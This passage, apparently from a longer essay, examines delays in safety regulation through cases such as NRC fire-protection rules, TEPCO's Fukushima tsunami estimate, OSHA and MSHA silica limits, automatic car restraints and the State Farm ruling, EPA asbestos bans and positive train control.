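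The NRC made the switch voluntary. In 1998 its staff were unsure they could show that requiring it would improve safety enough to satisfy the backfit rule. When they considered other risk-based rules that year, they also worried that making those rules compulsory would imply that plants under the existing rules were less safe.

The NRC offered enforcement discretion as an incentive to adopt NFPA 805. Once an owner sent a letter of intent, the agency refrained from penalising certain fire-protection breaches, including existing ones that the switch could reasonably correct. This protection lasted up to two years while the owner prepared an application, then continued until the agency decided on it (NRC, 2008). The NRC extended the two-year period to three years (NRC, 2006). NRC's *Interim Enforcement Policy for Certain Fire Protection Issues* (2011) records a further extension so that owners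 could learn from two pilot plants. It also records the staff's concern about reviewing so many applications.

Critics thought the policy rewarded delay. Facing South's *Congressional watchdog to probe nuclear fire safety* (2007) reported that violators would be safe from sanctions until 2015. Local officials in North Carolina had raised concerns that led their congressman, David Price, to request the GAO study. The NRC kept some leverage, because an owner who abandoned the switch had to comply with the old rule or obtain exemptions.

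The work was harder than expected. One pilot plant budgeted $5 million to $10 million and spent $20 million, partly because its analysis showed that the plant needed more modifications. Few engineers could build the risk models. NRC officials also told GAO they believed many owners did not know exactly where important cables ran and had to trace them first. Tracing the cables was a real technical obstacle, but owners had been subject to rules on separating them for 30 years, so the owners' lack of knowledge also suggests that earlier compliance checks were weak.

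The NRC's *List of NFPA 805 Plant Status* (2017) shows that the pilot plants received approval in 2010 and Browns Ferry in October 2015, 40 years after the fire there. In February 2017 four plants were still waiting, and the NRC expected the last of them, Edwin I. Hatch in Georgia, to be ready in 2020.

Hatch's owner sent its letter of intent in October 2013 and received three years of enforcement discretion. In an order published in the Federal Register (2016), the NRC extended this by 18 months because the owner needed more time for its risk model and design changes. The NRC considered the wait safe because the owner would keep making changes that reduced fire risk. The owner applied on the last permitted day, in April 2018. The NRC approved the switch in June 2020 (Lamb, 2020, *Issuance of Amendments Nos. 304 and 249*), ending exemptions that dated from 1981, 1984 and 1987.

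The physical work remained unfinished after approval. Gayheart (2022), in *License Amendment Request to Revise the NFPA 805 Fire Protection Program*, told the NRC that Hatch needed further changes to its circuit breakers and that three cable trays lacked covers that were included in the risk model. The deadlines were spring 2023 for one reactor and spring 2024 for the other, more than 43 years after Appendix R. That figure overstates how long Hatch went without protection, because the plant had lawful exemptions from some of the rule's requirements and had to keep temporary measures in place until the work was done.

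### Was the delay dangerous?

American plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and the NRC classed all of them as having limited safety significance. Thirteen reached the level of an "alert", but none threatened a safe shutdown. Plants reported another 27 between January 2008 and November 2011, so the rate fell from nearly ten a year to about seven, although the total number of fires is only a rough guide to the risk of a serious one.

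The NRC and the industry both stress that no fire since Browns Ferry has threatened a reactor's ability to shut down. This is good evidence that such fires are uncommon, but weaker evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. American reactors ran for a combined total of fewer than 4,000 years between 1975 and 2012, too few to rule out an accident expected once in several thousand years of operation. Experts similarly told GAO that they doubted the precision of the new risk models because the models had little data on major fires.

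### Japan's voluntary measures and the 2006 re-check

In 1992 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, encouraged utilities to prepare for accidents that melt the core but left the measures to them. The utilities planned mainly for failures that begin inside a plant and gave little attention to earthquakes and tsunamis.

In September 2006 the commission issued a new seismic guideline, under which plants should remain safe even in a tsunami that was very unlikely but could occur during their lifetime. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the plants, asked utilities to check existing reactors against the guideline. The standard now had formal endorsement, but NISA had no clear legal power to impose new standards on licensed plants until legislators changed Japan's nuclear law in 2012.

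The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, filed an interim report in March 2008 that left tsunamis to be covered later. After the disaster, Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission, which reported in 2012 that TEPCO should have finished the rest of the re-check in June 2009 but had internally postponed it until January 2016. It also found that TEPCO had carried out none of the necessary earthquake reinforcement on reactors 1 to 3, the three that melted down.

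### The 15.7-metre estimate

A government earthquake-research body had concluded in 2002 that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's north-east coast, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. For the re-check, TEPCO's engineers modelled an earthquake off Fukushima like one that had struck farther north in 1896. In March 2008 they calculated that the tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. TEPCO's previous estimate was below six metres, and reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

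In July 2008 Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter before TEPCO built anything. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

There were real scientific doubts about the 2002 assessment. The research body had rated its own confidence in it as fairly low, and the government's disaster-planning council had not adopted it for the coast off Fukushima. The close match between 15.7 metres and the height the water reached in 2011 is partly a coincidence, since the real earthquake was far larger than the modelled one. These doubts justified further study of the hazard, but they do not explain why TEPCO took no interim precautions at the plant.

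### What the Diet's commission found

The Diet's commission placed much of the blame on the relationship between the utilities and their regulators. According to its report, TEPCO opposed new rules because it feared they would interrupt its plants' operation and weaken its position in lawsuits. It drew out negotiations through the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' trade body. The commission called the result regulatory capture.

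The commission also documented that regulators were reluctant to add requirements for reasons other than lobbying over a particular measure. They had told the public that the plants were safe, and new requirements would have cast doubt on that claim. In the 1990s they asked utilities to help write the justification for not planning for a long loss of all power. NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off electricity at Fukushima Daiichi and that TEPCO had not dealt with the danger, but it gave the company no specific instructions. NISA also failed to pass on measures that the United States introduced after the September 2001 attacks, and the commission thought these might have prevented the accident.

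The evidence of industry pressure is strongest for severe-accident rules in general. For the tsunami estimate, the more direct cause was a decision inside TEPCO. NISA could not have evaluated an estimate it had not received, but it could have insisted on the overdue re-check.

### The courts disagree

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The court considered the 2002 assessment credible enough to require action. It accepted that asking the engineering society for a study was reasonable, but not that TEPCO could leave the plant unprotected in the meantime. It found that watertight doors and similar protection for key buildings and rooms could probably have prevented the disaster.

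The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment in June 2025. It held that the executives had not had firm enough grounds to foresee such a tsunami, and based its decision largely on whether the warning was strong enough to justify shutting the plant down. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two of the same executives on criminal negligence charges.

In a separate case in June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for failing to order protection. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the real tsunami, which was larger and came from a wider range of directions. One judge dissented, partly because the state could also have required watertight buildings.

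The disagreement therefore depends partly on which precaution each court had in mind. An uncertain estimate may be too weak to justify closing a plant but strong enough to justify watertight doors. The NRC tolerated long delays in fire protection, but it expected owners to post fire watches or take other temporary measures. TEPCO took no comparable measures against a 15.7-metre tsunami while the engineers studied the estimate.

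## Slow rulemaking: the silica standard and how long rules take

American nuclear plants took decades to comply with an existing fire rule, but most of the delay over silica dust came before there was a rule. Workers breathe in crystalline silica when they drill, cut or grind stone and concrete. The particles scar the lungs, causing an incurable disease called silicosis, and can also cause lung cancer. The danger had long been known by the 1970s. In the early 1930s, more than 750 of some 3,000 men who dug the Hawks Nest tunnel in West Virginia died from the dust, according to KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat*.

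In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, recommended a limit of 50 micrograms of silica per cubic metre of air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces, adopted that limit in March 2016, as Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica* reports. It was OSHA's first new silica rule since 1971.

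Critics usually cite the 42-year gap between NIOSH's recommendation and OSHA's final rule, but NIOSH can only recommend limits. OSHA's staff began work on a standard in 1997, and the agency first formally endorsed the lower limit when it proposed a rule in August 2013. The final rule followed 31 months later, a short interval for OSHA.

### The steps before a proposal

OSHA may take up a hazard because of a petition, research by NIOSH or findings by OSHA's own inspectors. It tells the public by listing the topic on its twice-yearly regulatory agenda, or by issuing an advance notice or a request for information. None of this commits the agency to finishing, and GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), which sets out the process step by step, notes that OSHA can stop working on a standard without announcing it.

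Gathering evidence is usually the slowest part of making a rule. Courts can strike down most federal agencies' rules as "arbitrary and capricious", but OSHA has to meet a generally stricter test and support each standard with "substantial evidence". In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not found that existing exposures posed a "significant risk". Since then, OSHA has generally prepared a numerical risk assessment for each health standard.

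OSHA must also show, industry by industry, that employers have the technology to meet a limit and can afford it over the long term. For silica, that meant studying building sites, factories, shipyards and hydraulic fracturing. OSHA's staff gather much of this information by visiting workplaces, but usually only where the employer agrees, so a firm can hinder the research without lobbying. To survey a whole industry instead, the staff need at least a year to design the questionnaire and get the White House budget office to approve it.

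OSHA is also one of three federal agencies that must consult a panel of small businesses before proposing a rule that would significantly affect many of them. Officials told GAO that this adds about eight months and duplicates later public hearings. Rules with an expected economic impact above $500 million also need an outside review of the science.

Rules are also delayed by periods when nobody is working on them. The political appointees who run OSHA stay for about three years and tend to bring new priorities. In the late 1990s the agency assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to a rule on ergonomics, which covered injuries from lifting and repetitive movement, compared with five for a typical standard. It issued the final rule a year after proposing it, and Congress then annulled it. Experts told GAO that the effort had drawn staff away from other standards. The silica rule, then in its early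 years, may have lost staff this way, although GAO's interviewees did not single it out.

OSHA can act faster by issuing an emergency standard that takes effect at once, but it must show that workers are in "grave danger" and replace the standard with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down at least part of five. For the last one, on asbestos, OSHA estimated that six months of lower exposure would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the projection too uncertain. OSHA had issued no more by the time of GAO's study. The emergency power is poorly suited to slow diseases like silicosis, because six months of exposure rarely kills anyone within that time.

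### White House review, hearings and the 2016 rule

OSHA sent its draft silica proposal to the White House in 2011. The White House budget office released it on 23 August 2013, "after more than two years", according to the construction-safety website Silica-Safe. For much of the same period, the office's regulatory branch, OIRA, was also holding up the backup-camera rule. Carmakers and silica employers are different lobbies, so two long reviews at once suggest that the White House had its own reasons for caution about expensive rules, though both industries' objections may also have contributed to the delays.

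OSHA then held public hearings, which are more like a trial than the written comment process most agencies use. An administrative law judge presides and may let participants cross-examine one another. Participants can also submit more evidence afterwards, which OSHA has to consider. The final text goes back to the White House for a second review before publication.

OSHA announced that construction firms had until June 2017 to comply with most of the 2016 rule, and other employers had until June 2018. Some employers had longer to offer medical examinations, and those in hydraulic fracturing had longer to install dust controls.

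Industry groups and unions both sued, but the rule OSHA had produced after years of analysis survived. In December 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected all of the industry's objections. It agreed with the unions on one point, that OSHA had not adequately explained why it left out protections for workers whose doctors advise them to stop working around silica.

### The cost of two years

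OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent more than 600 deaths and 900 cases of silicosis a year. If the White House review delayed it by two years, the cost was

2 years × 600 deaths a year = 1,200 deaths.

This assumes that OSHA would otherwise have finished two years earlier, that employers would have complied fully, and that the agency's estimate is right. The figure of 600 is also for the rule's full effect, which takes decades to appear because the diseases develop slowly. Few of the 1,200 would have died during the review. Most would fall ill later in life, many after they retire, because they breathed more dust for those two years.

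The same multiplication over 42 years gives about 25,000 deaths, but that number means little. It assumes that the workforce, dust levels and equipment were the same from 1974 on as in 2016, and that OSHA could have issued the rule on the day NIOSH recommended it.

### Miners: adopted but not enforced

OSHA's limit does not cover mines, which the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) regulates. The silica standards for mines are essentially those of the early 1970s and allow about 100 micrograms. Coal miners now cut through more sandstone because the easy-to-reach seams are running out. In August 2026 NIOSH reported that almost one in three central Appalachian miners with at least 25 years underground had tested positive for black lung, a disease caused by coal and silica dust. The rate was one in five in 2018 and under one in ten in 1999.

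MSHA adopted the limit of 50 in April 2024, eight years after OSHA. Coal mines had to comply by 14 April 2025, and metal, stone and other mines by 8 April 2026. Trade groups challenged the rule in the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which stayed the compliance deadlines on 11 April 2025, three days before the first. The challengers included the National Stone, Sand & Gravel Association and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Open to Revising Embattled Biden-Era Silica Rule* (2025), an association of companies that mine clay for products such as cat litter.

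In April 2026, MSHA indefinitely postponed the changes for metal and stone mines, stating that the court had left it no discretion (*Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica and Improving Respiratory Protection*, 2026). It still enforces the older standards, according to an MSHA bulletin from the same week (*Silica Enforcement for Metal and Nonmetal and Coal Mines*, 2026). The court's action only partly explains the delay. KFF Health News reports that the Trump administration also paused enforcement in April 2025. That November, MSHA's lawyers told the court that the agency would reconsider parts of the rule, according to Safety+Health (*MSHA to 'reconsider' rule on protecting miners from silica exposure*).

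The revised proposal reached the White House in early May 2026 (E&E News, *White House launches review of proposed black lung rule*). Northey and Bogardus (2026), in *White House completes review of black lung dust rule*, reported the end of the review on 12 August. The review took about three months, compared with more than two years for OSHA's draft. MSHA was revising an existing rule and had less to analyse, but it was also proposing what the administration wanted, a measure that it expects to count as deregulation.

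MSHA released the proposal on 10 November 2026. It cited the stay as one of its reasons for writing a new rule, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026). The lawsuit therefore delayed the existing rule and also gave MSHA a reason to change it.

The limit would remain at 50 micrograms, but mine operators would decide how often to test the air. WKYU-FM's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026) explains that MSHA could fine a company only if samples taken by MSHA inspectors were at least 21% over the limit. A mine could reach about 60 micrograms without a penalty. New miners outside the coal industry would no longer need a medical examination, which can later help prove that the work caused their illness. MSHA expects the changes to save operators $28.7 million a year, including $2.4 million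 in coal. The National Mining Association welcomed the proposal on a first reading, while the National Black Lung Association's president called it "an earlier death sentence".

Opponents also argue that the federal mine-safety law forbids MSHA to weaken a standard. But Emily Sarver, a mining expert at Virginia Tech who is also worried about the dust, told Grist (*As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes 'deregulatory' protections*) that she would rather see the new proposal go ahead than spend more years under the old limit waiting for the 2024 version. She also considers the 2024 sampling scheme chaotic because it relies on many different laboratories. Her preference makes sense if the alternative is years of litigation, although a limit that operators largely monitor themselves may protect miners less in practice than on paper. Public comments are due by 11 January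 2027.

### GAO's count of 58 standards

The silica rule took a long time even for OSHA. GAO examined all 58 standards that OSHA had classed as significant and finished between 1981 and 2010. It measured the time from the first request for information or advance notice, or from the first entry on the regulatory agenda if there was neither, until the final rule appeared. The average was seven years and nine months.

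| Decade finished | Standards | Months from start to final rule | Months from proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| All, including one from 2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

About 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal, so an outsider who starts paying attention only then misses more than half of the delay.

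The jump between the 1980s and the 1990s is partly an artefact of the method. Congress created OSHA in the early 1970s, so a standard finished in 1983 could have taken at most about twelve years, while one finished in 1996 could have taken twenty-five. The scaffolding standard was the slowest, taking 19 years from 1977 to 1996. GAO could not find out why, and Revae Moran, who directed the study, said in Safety+Health's *A delayed process* that the reasons were "not documented anywhere". Without that record, nobody can say how much of the 19 years was due to lobbying, which seriously limits any claim about causes.

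The fastest standard, which took 15 months, set or updated limits for more than 400 air contaminants. A court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. The only other standard in the health group to be completely overturned was the ergonomics rule, which OSHA had rushed from proposal to final text. Two cases are too few to show that rushed rules are more likely to be overturned, and Congress also had political objections to the ergonomics rule. But OSHA officials told GAO that the 1992 decision discouraged them from combining many limits in one rulemaking.

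OSHA's process also takes about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). What legislators ask for explains part of the difference. Congress or a court set timetables for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average.

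### Is American rulemaking ossified?

Many legal scholars attribute figures like these to ossification, in which added procedures and demanding courts make American rulemaking slow and rare. OSHA seems to be a clear example. Congress and presidents have added requirements since 1980, and courts have demanded more evidence. The agency finished 23 significant standards in the 1990s and 10 in the 2000s. Several experts told GAO that losing lawsuits had led OSHA to try to make its standards impervious to challenge. OSHA officials denied trying to make them "bulletproof" and pointed out that the agency is often sued anyway.

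Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim on a different agency, the Interior Department. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) examined how many rules the department issued from 1950 to 1990, and how quickly, before and after many of the new procedures arrived. If the procedures were severely hindering rulemaking, the department should have issued fewer rules and taken longer over them. The paper found mixed and fairly weak evidence for this, as the department continued to issue many rules reasonably quickly.

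The two findings are compatible. The Interior Department manages public land and wildlife, and many of its rules are routine. Few need anything like OSHA's proof that every affected industry can afford a new limit. Public Citizen's 2016 study of rulemaking times also found that economically significant rules took longer than others. An average over all federal rules mostly reflects routine ones, while contested safety measures are among the slower ones.

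As with the camera rule, how long the silica standard took depends on the starting point. It took eight months less than OSHA's average if the count starts at its proposal. Measured from 1997, though, it took about 19 years, tying with the scaffolding standard as one of the slowest OSHA has issued.

In *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter analysed thousands of rules from across the federal government and found that agencies adjust their pace to the politics. They hurry a rule when the president, Congress and the courts are likely to accept it, and delay it when they expect opposition. A rulemaking may therefore take a long time because the agency is waiting for a better moment, and simpler procedures would not shorten that wait. Such delays also make the influence of lobbying harder to detect,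 since officials who expect opposition may slow down before anyone has lobbied them.

MSHA's record is hard to explain by procedure alone. Courts review its rules under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, which is more lenient than the test for OSHA's rules, and it regulates a single industry whose mines its inspectors visit at least twice a year. GAO's interviewees thought these conditions made rulemaking easier than at OSHA, yet MSHA adopted the same silica limit eight years after OSHA did.

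None of these studies can measure the delay for a rule that an agency never started, and GAO's average also leaves out rules still unfinished in 2010. Silica was one of them, after 13 years of work, along with standards on beryllium and on walking surfaces. Including these rules would raise the average by an unknown amount. The larger omission is the hazards that never reached the agenda. In its first two years, OSHA could adopt existing industry standards without the usual procedure, and it adopted hundreds of requirements that way. By 2012 it had left the vast majority of them unchanged, despite decades of advances in equipment, and the law set no date for reviewing them.

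## Lawsuits and extended deadlines: car restraints and train control

A court suspended the miners' silica rule after it was final. Once a rule or law exists, opponents can delay it by suing, or a legislature can postpone its deadline, as the European Union did in 2026 for some of its AI rules.

A court reviewing a rule has three main options. It can stay the rule, which suspends it during the lawsuit, as the Eighth Circuit did with the silica rule and, in 2023, with federal security checks on water systems. It can vacate the rule, which cancels it. Or it can remand the rule, which returns it to the agency to repair or explain. Courts often vacate and remand together. A remand can cause as much delay as a cancellation if the court sets no deadline for the agency's answer.

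### Car restraints, 1969 to 1981

The Transportation Department required seat belts in new cars from the late 1960s, but few people wore them. Only 20 to 30% of people used lap belts, and 1 to 5% used a lap and shoulder belt together, according to figures that Judge Peck (1973), in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, took from the industry's earlier lawsuit. The department wanted automatic restraints, which work without the occupant doing anything, either airbags or belts fixed to the door that close around the occupant as it shuts. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that they could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

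Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject. The main changes to the deadline were these:

| Decision | When automatic restraints were due |
|---|---|
| Advance notice, July 1969 | January 1972 |
| Proposed rule, 1970 | January 1973 |
| Final rule, November 1970 | July 1973 for front seats |
| Reissued rule, March 1971 | August 1973 |
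| Amendment, February 1972 | August 1975 |
| Appeals court ruling, 1972 | A reasonable time after the agency specified a better test dummy |
| Extension, 1975 | August 1976 |
| Secretary Coleman, December 1976 | No date |
| Secretary Adams, 1977 | Model years 1982 (large cars) to 1984 (all cars) |
| Secretary Lewis, April 1981 | September 1982 for large cars |
| Rescission, October 1981 | Never |

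Carmakers prompted many of the early changes. They complained in court that the standard kept changing, but Judge Peck (1972) replied in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* that they had requested almost all of the changes themselves. Most of these changes relaxed the requirements or gave the companies more time.

The carmakers lost most of that case. The court held that the government could force them to develop technology that did not yet exist. But the law required safety standards to be "objective", and the specifications for the crash-test dummy were so loose that two laboratories could get different results from the same car. The court told the agency to specify a better dummy and to delay automatic restraints until a reasonable time afterwards. Judge William Miller, dissenting in part, argued that "objective" applied to the safety standard, not to the equipment used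 to check it. He warned that the ruling would postpone the restraints indefinitely, and Peck himself described its effect the same way a few months later.

The objection to the dummy had merit, because the agency had admitted that differences between dummies could jeopardise the results. The agency had promised not to penalise a carmaker if its car passed the company's own test but failed the government's because of the dummy. The court did not think this promise could replace a proper specification. A similar challenge could delay a rule that relied on AI evaluations if different testers got different results from the same model.

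The carmakers had also asked for an alternative, the ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Most companies chose it for the 1974 model year. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned it as a way of meeting the standard. Congress also gave itself a veto over future standards that relied on anything other than belts. William Coleman suspended the automatic-restraint requirement in 1976. He accepted that the technology was feasible and affordable but expected the public to resist it, so he proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars instead. His successor, Brock Adams, cancelled the trial within months and restored the requirement.

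### The State Farm ruling

In February 1981 a new secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule because of the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA gave a different reason when it rescinded the rule that October. It said it could no longer predict a significant increase in belt use, so it would be unreasonable to make the industry spend $1 billion. In 1977 the agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and most of these belts could be unhooked and left that way.

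The carmakers' choice of the weakest way to comply thus became the reason for repeal. NHTSA had contributed to the problem. In 1974 it accepted detachable belts at a carmaker's suggestion, on condition that an interlock and a buzzer discouraged people from detaching them. When Congress banned those devices, NHTSA dropped the condition but still allowed the belts.

State Farm, a large car insurer, and an insurers' trade group sued. In June 1983 all nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the repeal was unlawful because NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags alone. If detachable belts did not work, the agency could have stopped accepting them and kept the rest of the standard.

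The justices split five to four on the automatic belts. Surveys had found that 34% of drivers wore the manual belts in Volkswagen Rabbits and 84% wore the automatic ones. NHTSA distrusted these figures because the Rabbits had interlocks and their buyers were not typical. In the 1980 Chevette, which had no interlock, the figures were 31% and 70%, so the interlock does not seem to explain most of the difference. The majority accepted that the agency could discount the Rabbit surveys but said it had overlooked inertia, since someone who reconnects an automatic belt once is protected on every later trip until they detach it again. Justice William Rehnquist, for the minority, thought NHTSA had explained itself adequately on belts and that a newly elected administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently.

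The ruling made it harder to repeal a safety rule than to refuse to adopt one, because an agency that repeals a rule has to explain why it now rejects its earlier findings. The NRC's commissioners did not have to explain such a reversal when they decided not to require filtered vents, because they had never required them before.

State Farm gave less protection against delay. In a footnote, the Supreme Court said that NHTSA could lawfully have suspended the requirement temporarily, or moved its date, while it studied an airbag mandate. The Court also sent the matter back to the agency without restoring the old deadlines. Relying on manufacturers' statements, NHTSA had already told the appeals court that compliance was not practicable before September 1985.

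### From State Farm to airbags

In 1984 the Transportation Department adopted a new standard that required automatic restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in beginning in September 1986, as the Justice Department later explained to the Supreme Court. Secretary Elizabeth Dole included an escape clause that would end the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws. Not enough states did. Carmakers could still install automatic belts instead of airbags. Congress ended that choice in the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991, which required airbags for both front seats in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

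That was 28 years after the first notice. The courts caused only part of the delay. The 1972 ruling removed the deadline, but Coleman suspended the requirement for his own reasons, and the 1983 ruling revived a measure the executive branch had abandoned.

The early airbags could also injure or kill children and small adults. In 1996 NHTSA made a plan to reduce the danger, and in 1998 Congress ordered a rule on it. The agency explained in the Federal Register that the new tests used dummies of several sizes, while the old ones had used only an average-sized man. A mandate in the 1970s would probably have caused some of these injuries sooner, but by NHTSA's estimates it would also have saved thousands of lives a year once most cars had the equipment.

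### A postponement that a court cancelled

On 13 January 2017, a week before the Obama administration ended, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the Chemical Disaster Rule. It tightened safety duties at chemical plants after a series of explosions and required some plants to hire outside auditors after an accident. Industry groups sued, and the new administration postponed the rule three times in five months, according to JD Supra. The last postponement moved the rule's effective date to 19 February 2019.

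The Clean Air Act lets EPA suspend a rule of this kind for three months while it reconsiders. EPA claimed that its general rulemaking power allowed it to take 20 months. In August 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*. The court held that EPA could not use a general power to avoid a specific limit and had not properly explained its change of mind, according to Justia's *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (2018). The judges wrote that EPA was in effect suspending the rule while it decided "what it wants to do", as E&E News' *Court torpedoes Trump EPA bid to delay safety standards* reports. They vacated EPA's postponement, which brought the safety rule into force sooner.

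In *Community Groups Force EPA to End Delay of Chemical Disaster Rule*, Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represented some of the challengers, counted more than 58 major incidents during the delay. This count does not measure the harm the delay caused, because nobody knows how many of the incidents the rule would have prevented, and several of its main requirements were not due until 2021. EPA repealed most of those requirements through a full rulemaking in December 2019, so most of the rule was never carried out, even though the challengers had won their case against the postponement.

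The car-safety law had no equivalent of the three-month limit, which helps explain why the Supreme Court was more tolerant of delay in State Farm. A court's willingness to undo a postponement depends heavily on whether the law limits how long an agency may wait.

### Two asbestos bans

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral used in insulation and brake linings, causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. EPA began work on restricting it in 1979, proposed several kinds of ban in 1986, and in 1989 banned most products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is about $2 million to $5 million a life.

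The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban in 1991. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Smith (1991) applied the "substantial evidence" test, the stricter standard that OSHA also has to meet. For some products, most of EPA's case rested on exposure estimates borrowed from similar situations. EPA first revealed its plan to use these estimates after its hearings had closed, so opponents could not challenge them. The law also required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" regulation that gave adequate protection, and the court held that EPA had not given those words enough weight.

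EPA issued the rule after reviewing more than a hundred studies over ten years. The complaint about late disclosure was fair, and EPA could have avoided it by reopening the comment period. The "least burdensome" requirement was harder to meet, because the agency had to show that milder measures would not be enough. That November, the court clarified that the ban survived only for products that nobody was making, importing or processing when EPA issued it (*Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1991). EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law, according to Rothschild (2024).

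Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and in March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos known to enter the country. Industry groups sued, arguing that the ban went too far. Unions and health groups also sued, because they thought it was too weak. The Trump administration defended the rule at a hearing in June 2026 (Borst 2026, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*).

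The case went to the Fifth Circuit again. On 19 November 2026, Judge Engelhardt (2026) dismissed every challenge in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* because no challenger had shown standing, a concrete injury that gives a party the right to sue. The industry groups had said almost nothing about which of their members the ban harmed or how. The ban therefore remains in force, with its phased compliance dates. According to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), it is the first asbestos ban under this law to survive an appeal, though it does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

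The dismissal did not settle whether EPA had the power to issue the ban. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court, with one judge in common, had cancelled EPA's similar rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, finding that the agency had exceeded its authority and lacked evidence. Better-prepared challengers might well have defeated the asbestos ban too. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* explains that lawsuits over three more chemicals are paused or may soon be, and that EPA is considering how the methylene chloride ruling affects at least two of them.

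The asbestos lawsuit did not stop companies from complying. In May 2026 the industry groups dropped one of their three claims because the affected firms were already meeting the requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026). The court stayed the silica rule's deadlines, so mine operators did not have the same reason to start complying.

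### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) uses satellite positioning, radio and onboard computers to track a train, and brakes it if the driver fails to. It is designed to prevent trains from colliding with each other, derailing from excessive speed, running into work zones, or passing through a wrongly set switch.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, traces the need for positive train control (PTC) to a 1969 collision between two commuter trains in Darien, Connecticut, that killed four people. The board made its first recommendation on the subject in 1970 and put PTC on its list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990. In all, it investigated 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented, which killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to Trains (2021).

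The Federal Railroad Administration, which could have required the system, told Congress more than once that the safety benefits would not cover the cost. When it later had to write a rule, it put the cost over 20 years at roughly $10 billion to $13 billion and the safety benefits at under $1 billion. The NTSB's count also implies a high cost for each life saved:

305 deaths ÷ 50 years ≈ 6 deaths a year, or about 120 over 20 years

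$10 billion to $13 billion ÷ 120 ≈ $80 million to $110 million per death prevented

This leaves out injuries, damaged property and the risk of a train releasing poisonous gas in a city, so the true cost per life saved is lower. Even so, the railways had a serious economic argument, because PTC's costs were about twenty times its estimated safety benefits, a worse ratio than for filtered vents.

Congress overrode it after a crash on 12 September 2008, when a commuter train hit a freight train at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. The commuter train's driver had been sending text messages. Sumwalt (2018), testifying as the NTSB's chairman, told a House committee that PTC could have prevented the collision. A month after the crash, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required PTC by 31 December 2015 on lines that carried passengers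 or cargoes poisonous to inhale. James Hall, a former NTSB chairman, said it had taken a "tombstone mentality" to make Congress act.

### Why the 2015 deadline moved

Two technical problems made the date hard to meet. PTC needs radio frequencies for trains and trackside equipment to exchange messages, but the 2008 law did not set any aside. The large freight railways bought their own, while commuter railways had to find some in crowded cities. Building the antennas was also slow. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, halted construction of thousands of antenna poles for about a year while it worked out how to review their effect on historic and tribal sites.

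The other problem was interoperability. American railways routinely run their locomotives on one another's tracks, so a locomotive's equipment has to work with the system on every line it uses. A company could therefore install everything on its own lines and still have to wait for other companies. Carmakers did not have this problem with airbags, which work whether or not other cars have them.

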